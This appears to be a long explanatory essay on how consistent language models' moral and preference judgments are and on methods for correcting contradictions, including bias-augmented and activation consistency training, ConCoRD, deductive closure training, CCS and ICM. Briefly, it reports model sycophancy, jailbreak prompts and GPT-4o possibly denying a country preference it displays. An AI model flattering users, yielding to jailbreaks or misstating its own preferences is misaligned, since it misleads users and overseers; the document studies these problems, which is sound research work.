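The 78% figure represents seven of nine pairs of replies. All nine pairs use the remarks about duty and concern one scenario, in which you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. Two-thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and ethical tradition produced no conflicts. Across all combinations, there were 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

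Even some of those 19 are doubtful. One remark about the dying mother describes lying to her as violating a universal duty, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above her welfare. Each includes the question of whether the act is morally correct. A model that approves of the lie *should* answer the two differently, because the acts are opposites.

In the paper's worked example, Llama's first reply made the right choice depend on motives and consequences, while its second made it depend on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long term. The paper treats the replies as inconsistent because these two conditions aren't equivalent, but someone could easily accept both.

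The evidence that model size explains the high figure is weak. Mistral, the smallest, had 4 conflicts in 36 pairs, Llama had 10, and GPT-OSS, the largest, had 5. The scoring method probably matters more, because two paragraphs that annotators have each turned into half a dozen formulas can conflict in many ways, while two one-word verdicts can conflict in only one. The high figure also comes from only nine pairs, so each additional conflict adds 11 percentage points.

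The same model can also look fairly consistent or badly inconsistent depending on what a test varies. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), a training experiment, researchers tested a model before training it. Reversing the order of two options changed its verdict on 14.3% of a set of highly ambiguous scenarios. When it was given personal conflicts told from each side in turn, it agreed with both narrators 45.3% of the time.

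### Saying no and doing nothing

Some inconsistencies come from a bias toward one kind of answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* and found two such biases. One is a tendency to answer "no", which produced the two noes in the roommate example. The other is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

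A single question can't distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no". If a model answers "no" when asked whether to report a colleague for fraud, it may have either bias. Also asking whether to keep quiet can help tell them apart, because a model biased toward inaction will answer "yes" to that question, while one biased toward "no" will answer "no" again.

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes this study. The models usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas, and did so more than the participants. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same omission bias, and every model except GPT-4o also tended to say no.

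Only the tendency to say no is clearly an inconsistency. Many philosophers and ordinary people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model could apply this view to every case without contradicting itself.

The habit of saying no also depends partly on format, as Huang's experiment suggested. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments didn't hold up, because the presentation of the options had biased the answers. This is a clear failure of consistency, since the labels have no bearing on which option is right.

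### Rankings without cycles

Models do much better on transitivity. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". For each pair, the model had to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which state of the world it would prefer. The answers are preferences rather than verdicts about right and wrong, although some of the outcomes have obvious moral importance.

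The researchers then calculated how likely the model was to rank three randomly chosen outcomes in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of the sets would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single scale could account for a model's choices. They assumed that the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average *μ* with a spread *σ*, which gives the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* as

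$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \quad \text{with } d = \mu_x - \mu_y \text{ and } s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here *d* is the gap between the two averages, *s* is their combined spread, and the function *Φ* turns the ratio *d*/*s* into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. The researchers chose the values of *μ* and *σ* that best fitted some of a model's choices, then used those values to predict other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

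Newer models pass the same kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted scales predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit, and transitivity checks found no problem.

This is good evidence that the models' choices aren't random, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will often be far apart in value, and almost any sensible way of comparing them avoids cycles. Transitivity is harder to maintain over long chains of small differences, like the series of pains that runs from agony to an itch.

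The method also hides inconsistency caused by option order. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks option A counts as indifferent between the two outcomes. A test of option order would count the same behavior as a flip.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Preferences can be free of cycles and still be morally objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued American lives less than Chinese lives and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. They add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. If so, it violates the constraint that general claims should match verdicts on cases, even though it passes the test for transitivity.

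The ten-to-one ratio comes from a curve that the researchers fitted for each country *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here *U* is the value of saving *N* lives, *a* reflects how much the number of lives matters to the model, and *b* reflects how much it values saving a single life from that country. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is

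$$N = \exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the two values of *b* differ by 0.23. If *a* is 1, one Japanese life is worth about 1.3 American lives, but if *a* is 0.1, it is worth about ten. A large ratio can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a mild one in a model whose preferences depend little on how many people are saved.

The prompt presents two "observations about the state of the world", and the model picks which implied state it would prefer. The template itself doesn't specify that choosing one option means the people in the other will die, so the choice isn't presented as a trade, either. Preferring one piece of good news to another is very different from sacrificing ten people to save one.

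Critics have focused on the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint let a model value lives equally, with a four-point scale without one. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries. The paper concludes that such preferences come largely from the method of questioning and don't reveal stable ones inside the model. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

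As the critics say, a forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a firm commitment, but it can't easily produce a hierarchy from nothing. A model that was indifferent between American and Japanese lives should have chosen each about half the time once the researchers had averaged over both orders of the options. GPT-4o therefore probably did have some tendency to favor certain countries when asked in this way. The ten-to-one figure is much less trustworthy, and using it to predict what the model would do in an emergency would be a mistake.

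Such tendencies may even vary by context within a single model. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models rank countries differently depending on the context in which a developer has deployed them. A model could have a transitive ranking in each context and still contradict itself across contexts, and a test that used only one context would not detect the contradiction.

Even when a model ranks items consistently, its estimates of how much they are worth can be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a notebook, it should also estimate that they would be indifferent between the mug and the notebook plus $7. Ford and colleagues found that no single scale of value could faithfully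 summarize the models' estimates. Their questions weren't about ethics, but the same problem would affect a model that had to judge both whether a broken promise is worse than a minor injury and by how much.

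## How can a contradiction be turned into a correction?

A contradiction doesn't show which verdict to change, so every correction method needs a rule for choosing. A developer can decide in advance to trust the answer to one version of the question. A program can keep the verdicts the model is most confident in. A model can also write out what follows from its current verdicts and then train on that text. Any of these methods can select the wrong verdict.

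### Making two answers match

Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 90% when someone asks "Is it wrong to read your sister's diary?" and 40% when someone asks "Would reading your sister's diary be wrong?" The most direct way to train for paraphrase invariance is to penalize the gap. If *p* and *p′* are the two probabilities, a simple penalty is

$$L = (p - p')^2$$

which is 0.25 here. Training adjusts the model in small steps that reduce the penalty, so *p* falls and *p′* rises. If both moved equally easily, they would meet at 65%. That splits the difference between the two answers, which is no help if one of them was right. A model could also bring the penalty to zero by answering 65% to every question, so developers have to combine it with some other training that preserves what the model already does well.

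Researchers who work on language models usually pick a side instead. They treat one version of the question as the clean one and train the model to repeat its answer to that version when the question comes with a distraction. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method of this kind, known as BCT:

1. Ask the model a plain question and save its reply.
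2. Add a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", choosing the hinted answer at random.
3. Train the model to give the saved reply to the question with the hint.

Write *x* for the plain question, *x′* for the version with the hint, *π₀* for the model before training and *π_θ* for the model in training. The quantity to minimize is

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')\big]$$

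The loss is small when the model in training gives a high probability to the saved reply *y*. The target is therefore the model's own answer to the plain question, and the model learns to keep that answer under pressure whether it was right or wrong.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a particular wrong answer when a hint favored it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced this excess from 23 percentage points to 3 on new sets of questions. A control, which trained the model on its own replies to questions without hints, reduced it only to 16. BCT also reduced the average effect of eight other biases, not included in the training, from 43 points to 27.

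The training barely reduced the effect of option order. When GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better of two texts, swapping them changed its choice 51% of the time before training and 49% afterwards. Chua and colleagues suspect that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to ignore. A developer who wanted moral verdicts that don't depend on option order would probably have to train on swapped options directly.

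### Sycophancy and the choice of target

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is mistaken. At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT against a method that works on a model's internal computations. As a model reads a prompt, it builds up a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text at each of its layers. Activation consistency training (ACT) penalizes the distance between the activations for the two prompts:

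$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_\theta^{t,l}(x') - h_0^{t,l}(x) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at position *t* and layer *l*, and the subscripts distinguish the model being trained from the original, which stays fixed. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share. ACT uses no replies, so its target is the original model's activations on the plain question.

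The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer that a user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on the same test without suggestions changed by at most 2.5 points. But the choice of training target mattered a lot. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

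Training a model to match its own answers helps only if those answers are good. Irpan and colleagues warn that such training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request, they kept only the requests that the model had refused when they were worded plainly. This was easy because they already knew that refusal was correct. Filtering moral dilemmas the same way would require knowing which of the model's verdicts on the plainly worded dilemmas were right.

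Later work has improved the training procedure but kept the same target. With BCT, a model copies replies that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model answer the question with the hint afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain question, then scores each token *yₜ* of the reply (a token is a word or piece of a word):

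$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The score is high when the hint has made a token more likely, and training lowers the score. Across three model families, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with this procedure and to 11.2% with copying saved replies. Copying also caused some large losses of ability, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. The new procedure mostly avoided such losses.

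### Ignoring good hints too

Users are sometimes right, so a model should ideally resist bad hints and follow good ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether models learn to do this. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with BCT, ACT and two related methods. They then took questions the models got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

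This is expected from the formulas, since a model can minimize any of these penalties by ignoring hints altogether. Some of the targets were also wrong. The hint was correct on 239 of the 1,213 training questions, and Gemma's plain answer disagreed with it on 144 of those. In those 144 cases, BCT trained the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

The training also carried over poorly to hints in a new position. All the hints in training came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues put them at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for choosing the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. On Llama, this method's effect depended much less on where the hint appeared.

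Moral questions make this problem worse because a user's remark can be part of the case, as in the dispute about the girlfriend's tea. A model should probably disregard "I think it's fine to read her diary", but not "I think it's fine, because she asked me to". Larger models may be better at telling such remarks apart, but the training objective doesn't require it.

### Keeping the most confident verdicts

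Invariance training needs two versions of one question, so it can't resolve a cycle among three different comparisons, none of which is the clean one. In weighted repair, a program resolves the cycle by considering every combination of verdicts that the constraints allow and keeping the one with the highest total confidence.

Take the charity that asked a model to compare vaccinations (A), school meals (B) and wells (C). Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to A being better than B, 0.7 to B being better than C, and 0.6 to C being better than A. Each of these is more likely than not, so a model that answers the questions one at a time will affirm all three, which is a cycle. To score a combination, the program multiplies the probabilities of the verdicts in it. Reversing a verdict replaces its probability *p* with 1 − *p*. There are three ways to break the cycle by reversing a single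 verdict:

| Verdict reversed | Ranking, best first | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144 |
| A over B | B, C, A | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 |

Reversing two verdicts also breaks the cycle, but scores at most 0.096. The program therefore drops "C over A" and ranks vaccinations first, school meals second and wells last.

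Now suppose wells really are better than vaccinations, and the true ranking is C, A, B. The model began with two correct verdicts out of three, "A over B" and "C over A". The repair deleted "C over A" and kept "B over C", which is false, so only one of the three is now correct. The repair removed the contradiction but made the model less accurate, because it deleted the verdict the model was least confident in, and that verdict was correct.

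This can happen often even if the model's confidence is trustworthy. Suppose the three probabilities are perfectly accurate and independent, except that the true ranking can't be a cycle. The six possible rankings then have a combined score of 0.64. The winning ranking accounts for 0.224 of this, so its chance of being right is only 35%. The chance that "C over A" was correct is 41%. Choosing A, B, C is still the best single guess, but a developer who trained the model to assert it with full confidence would hide how likely it is to be wrong.

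Researchers have used this kind of repair on factual questions for years. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, described a system called ConCoRD. Their motivating example was a model that said that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet. ConCoRD uses one model to answer questions and a second to estimate whether any two answers conflict or one implies the other. Leaving aside some refinements, a program then looks for the set of answers that maximizes

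$$\prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{z_i} \times \prod_{(i,j)\ \text{violated}} (1 - q_{ij})$$

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if the program accepts statement *i* as true and 0 if it rejects it, and *pᵢ* is the first model's confidence in that statement. The second product covers pairs of answers that break a supposed logical relation, and *q* is the second model's confidence that the relation holds. The penalty for breaking a relation increases with *q*, so some contradictions may remain where the relation is doubtful.

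On simple facts, such as whether a lion can drink liquids, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of the smaller of two models from 0.831 to 0.914. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and mistaken yeses. The share of relevant logical rules that the model's answers respected rose from 0.835 to 0.920. Mitchell and colleagues also replaced the second model's estimates with rules that people had collected. The answers were then more consistent (0.934) but less accurate (an F1 of 0.862) than with the estimates, perhaps because the program applied the collected rules too rigidly.

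ConCoRD also has a setting that weighs the model's confidence in its answers against the relations between those answers. Mitchell and colleagues found that this setting needed careful tuning, and they tuned it on questions with known answers. Nobody could tune it this way for disputed moral questions without first choosing some answers to treat as correct.

### Training on the repaired answers

ConCoRD corrects a batch of answers but leaves the model as it was, so the same contradictions can return the next day. To make the correction last, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, added a training step. Their model, Llama 2 7B, first writes some factual claims, then writes further statements that each claim implies or contradicts. It estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a program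 selects the most probable consistent way of marking the statements true or false:

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; C(T) \prod_j p(t_j \mid s_j)$$

*T* is a complete set of marks, *tⱼ* is the mark for statement *sⱼ*, and *C(T)* is 1 if the marks are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The model then trains on the results.

Accuracy on a test of factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%, although nobody had labelled the training statements. Without the consistency step, accuracy still reached 77.5%, so about half the improvement didn't depend on it. Given two similar claims, only one of them true, the model called both true 34.4% of the time before training and 19.2% afterwards. A variant that generated only contradictions reduced this to 12.0%, but was no more accurate (72.0% against 73.0%).

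Akyürek and colleagues also proved that this kind of self-training improves a model's answer to a question under certain conditions. If *p\** is the chance that a claim the model starts from is correct, being given a correct, related claim must multiply the model's chance of answering correctly by at least 1/*p\**, on average. For example, if the model's starting claims are right 80% of the time and it would answer a question correctly 60% of the time unaided, a correct, related claim must raise that 60% to at least 75%. A lower *p\** requires a larger increase.

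The proof covers a simplified procedure without the consistency check. It helps explain why a model can learn from its own text, but it doesn't show that removing contradictions makes the model more accurate. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the technique to train a model toward a consistent set of falsehoods.

Other methods also rely on a model's existing tendencies. Some reward a model for giving its most common answer, while internal coherence maximization searches for labels that are consistent and predict one another.

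### Consistent authors, inconsistent model

A model can contradict itself even if everyone it learned from was consistent. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, explain this with a relative of the voting puzzle about three policies. Suppose three authors write about fishing:

| | Fish feel pain | If fish feel pain, angling for sport is wrong | Angling for sport is wrong |
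|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a pattern called the discursive dilemma. If a model learns how often people affirm each sentence separately, its verdicts will match the bottom row.

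Majority voting among consistent authors can produce a contradiction only where three or more statements clash together while any two are compatible. It can't explain why a model outputs "no" for both leaving the call and staying on it, because if every author recommends exactly one of the two, at least half of them must recommend the same one. It also can't fully explain the charity's cycle. A consistent author can accept at most two of the three comparisons, so the shares of authors who accept each one can add up to at most 2, but the model's probabilities add up to 2.1.

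To test the idea, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of a subset of 200 items, which you can think of as tennis players ordered by height. The authors wrote short texts in an artificial language that could express only that one item ranked above or below another. The researchers trained a new language model on each society's 101,000 texts, then measured its beliefs by hiding the relation between two items and recording the probability it gave each possible relation.

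When most of a society's authors had a view about a comparison, the model's confidence was close to the share of authors who accepted it. Some models violated up to one in five of the transitivity constraints tested. Models tended to be more inconsistent when their society's combined votes were more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54. This reasonably supports the diagnosis but leaves much of the variation between models unexplained.

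### Learning from one's own inferences

Betz and Richardson then trained each model on its own output for 600 steps. At every step, a program picked comparisons that the model rated highly probable and had the model extend them into longer texts. The program never checked whether these texts were logical. It kept sentences from the texts that the model rated most probable, hid the relation in each, and trained the model to restore it.

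Contradictions still became much rarer. For one group of societies, with 15 authors who disagreed a lot and stated only some of their beliefs, the share of violated constraints fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement.

The likely reason is that the models had learned to argue. Their training texts often moved from "*a* is taller than *b*" and "*b* is taller than *c*" to "*a* is taller than *c*". A model continuing such a text sometimes wrote a conclusion that it gave a low probability when asked directly, and training on the conclusion then raised that probability. The models' beliefs became less extreme at first and firmer later, so the models didn't remove the contradictions just by becoming unsure of everything.

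Betz and Richardson see in this a simple form of reflective equilibrium, since each model revised its beliefs a few at a time until they settled. But their measure of inconsistency is strict. Take three statements that can't all be true, and let *x₁* and *x₂* be the model's two lowest degrees of belief in them. The model violates the constraint if

$$x_1 + x_2 - 1 > 0$$

In the fishing example, two-thirds of the authors accept each premise and two-thirds reject the conclusion, so the left side is one-third. A model with those degrees of belief would count as inconsistent, even though they are coherent as probabilities and accurately reflect the authors' disagreement. Self-training may therefore have removed some reasonable uncertainty.

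We also learn little about ethics directly from the experiment. The language had two relations and no moral words, and the texts were full of valid arguments, which people who write about morality online often don't give. Betz and Richardson note that their setup had no ground truth, so they couldn't test whether the models' new beliefs were any closer to the truth. A model trained on the three authors' views about fishing could become consistent by settling on the view that angling is wrong, that fish don't feel pain, or that their pain doesn't make angling wrong. The outcome would depend on the arguments the model had learned to write.

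## How can a model label a whole set of cases when no answers are supplied?

Invariance training and weighted repair change some of the verdicts a model has already given. Two other methods label every case in an unlabeled set. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for the labels in a model's internal computations, while internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that fit together. Researchers first tested both mostly on questions with known answers so that they could grade the results.

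### Looking for truth inside a model

A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained on human ratings may learn to give answers that only look right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped to avoid both problems by ignoring what a model writes and examining its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. They guessed that activations contain some trace of whether a statement is true, and that logic could help find it, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

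CCS begins by turning each yes-no question into a contrast pair, with one version answered "Yes" and the other answered "No". For the question "Is it wrong to read your sister's diary?", one of the two versions is right, and CCS doesn't need a label showing which. CCS then records the model's activations for each version, written *φ(x⁺)* for "Yes" and *φ(x⁻)* for "No".

The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the program subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No":

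$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Next, the program trains a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b\big)$$

Here *θ* is a direction in the space of activations, *b* is an adjustable constant, and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself doesn't change. Writing *p⁺* and *p⁻* for the probabilities of the two versions, the program chooses *θ* and *b* to minimize the average over all pairs of

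$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower probability toward zero.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" on the diary question. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both would raise the total to 0.25. Giving 0 to both would make the second term 0 but the first term 1. To get a single answer, the program averages 0.9 with 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

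### Which group is the true one?

Swapping *p⁺* and *p⁻* leaves the loss unchanged, so a direction that gives high values to true statements does no better than one that gives high values to false statements. CCS can sort moral claims into two groups, but you can't tell from the loss which group contains the true ones.

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell which group is true without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. Whichever group the combined statement falls into is the false one. This works only if the model represents "and" properly. In their experiments, they instead tried both ways of naming the groups and reported the more accurate one, which requires knowing the answers.

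They tested six models on ten datasets, covering topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five of the models, excluding one that had trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as the accuracy of direct questioning did.

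The contrast pairs deserve much of the credit. Burns and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, on the differences between the two versions of each question. This reached 70.1% without the CCS loss. But it doesn't follow that consistency was irrelevant. If *s⁺* and *s⁻* are the positions of the two versions along some direction, the variance of their difference is

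$$\mathbb{E}[(s^+ - s^-)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(s^+)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s^-)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s^+ s^-]$$

because the subtraction of averages has already centered both on zero. The variance is large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and when they have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So the standard technique rewards much the same thing as the CCS loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025) have since rewritten CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of problem that principal component analysis solves. Their version has an exact solution and performs about as well.

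CCS also benefits from how its data were chosen. Burns and colleagues used equal numbers of examples with each answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that the method can fail without this balance. The subtraction step is probably one reason. If almost every act in a dataset is permissible, almost every "Yes, it's wrong" is false, and subtracting the average of their representations removes the information that they are false along with the effect of the word "Yes". A developer with unlabeled moral cases doesn't know whether the answers are balanced.

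A more basic problem is that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the loss just as well, as other researchers later proved in a formal setting. ICM is meant to address this by using more of what the model has learned.

### Labels that predict one another

The rule behind CCS connects two answers to the same question, but has nothing to say about how a verdict on theft bears on a verdict on fraud. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, most of them at Anthropic, introduced a score that takes such connections into account. For a set *D* of cases *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, the score is

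$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

The first sum is mutual predictability. To compute it, a program removes one label, puts all the other labeled cases into a pretrained model's prompt, and records the probability the model gives the missing label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is highest when the model can predict each label from the rest.

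The second part counts contradictions. The function *c* is 1 if two labels contradict each other under a rule a person has supplied, and 0 otherwise. The number *α* sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions, and Wen and colleagues usually started it at 50.

Mutual predictability alone would allow a useless solution in which every case gets the same label. If every case in the prompt is labeled "true", a language model will predict "true" for the next case regardless of its content, so identical labels predict one another extremely well.

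For a moral example, take four claims:

1. Lying to a customer is worse than being honest with her.
2. Being honest with a customer is worse than lying to her.
3. Keeping a lost wallet is worse than returning it.
4. Returning a lost wallet is worse than keeping it.

Exactly one of the first two claims must be true, and exactly one of the last two. This rule doesn't allow ties, which a developer might want in harder cases. The table compares four ways of labeling the claims, using invented probabilities. For simplicity, all four labels in each row are equally predictable. The double sum in the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

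| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions counted | Score with *α* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.96 | −0.16 | 4 | −12.2 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |

Labeling everything true scores highest on predictability alone. Once the score also penalizes contradictions, the ordinary view that lying and keeping the wallet are worse scores slightly higher. If the model had given each label in the first row a probability of 0.98, labeling everything true would still have scored highest. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions in practice, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

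### A search with four claims

Four claims have only 16 possible sets of labels, but a thousand claims have far too many to check. ICM therefore builds up its labels one at a time, using a procedure modeled on simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a change for the worse. A run on the four claims might go like this:

1. **Random start.** The program gives random labels to a few claims. Wen and colleagues typically used eight, but two will do here. Claims 2 and 3 both get "true", so the program starts with one good label and one bad one. If the model gives claim 2's label a probability of 0.2 and claim 3's a probability of 0.5, the score is 50 × (ln 0.2 + ln 0.5) = −115.1.
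2. **A new label.** The program picks claim 4 and gives it whichever label the model finds likelier, which is "false". The three labels now have probabilities of 0.15, 0.8 and 0.75, so the score falls to −120.4. The program may accept the new label anyway, by a rule explained below. Suppose it does.
3. **A contradiction.** The program picks claim 1. With the wallet labels in view, the model favors "true", which contradicts the label on claim 2. The program tries both consistent ways of labeling claims 1 and 2. "True, false" gives a score of −10.3 and "false, true" gives −183.3, so it keeps "true, false". This corrects the bad label from the start.
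4. **Acceptance.** The score has risen from −120.4 to −10.3, so the program accepts the change.

When a change lowers the score, so that the difference *Δ* is negative, the program accepts it with probability

$$e^{\Delta/T}, \qquad T = \max\left(0.01,\; \frac{10}{1 + 0.99\,\ln n}\right)$$

*T* is the temperature and *n* is the step number. In the run above, *Δ* was −5.3 and the temperature was 10, so the chance of acceptance was 59%. By the thousandth step, the temperature would be about 1.3, and a change with the same *Δ* would have a 2% chance of acceptance. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. The program can also change labels it has already assigned. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

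The third row of the table labels honesty as worse than lying and returning the wallet as worse than keeping it. These labels don't contradict each other, so the row loses only because they are harder for the model to predict. The model learned what "true" and "worse" mean from its training text, and ICM uses those meanings to determine which group is the true one.

### How good are the labels?

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on labels from ICM and tested them on new cases from four tasks. In TruthfulQA, the models judged whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were correct, and in their version of GSM8K, whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct. In Alpaca, they judged which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless, which makes it the closest of these tasks to ethics. In the fourth task, they judged which of two blog posts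 was more likely to be by a man.

The table gives the percentage of test cases on which each method agreed with the benchmark. The last column gives results for training on labels that came with the dataset or, for the methods compared with CCS on Alpaca, on labels from human annotators.

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
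| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than training on human labels. Each of those labels came from one person, whereas each test label came from a majority of four. The result therefore shows that ICM predicted the majority view better than training on single opinions did, but not that it judges harm better than people do.

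The gender task has answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Five people who tried it were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM. The model evidently picked up cues in the writing that the human judges missed, and training on the judges' labels would have made poor use of those cues.

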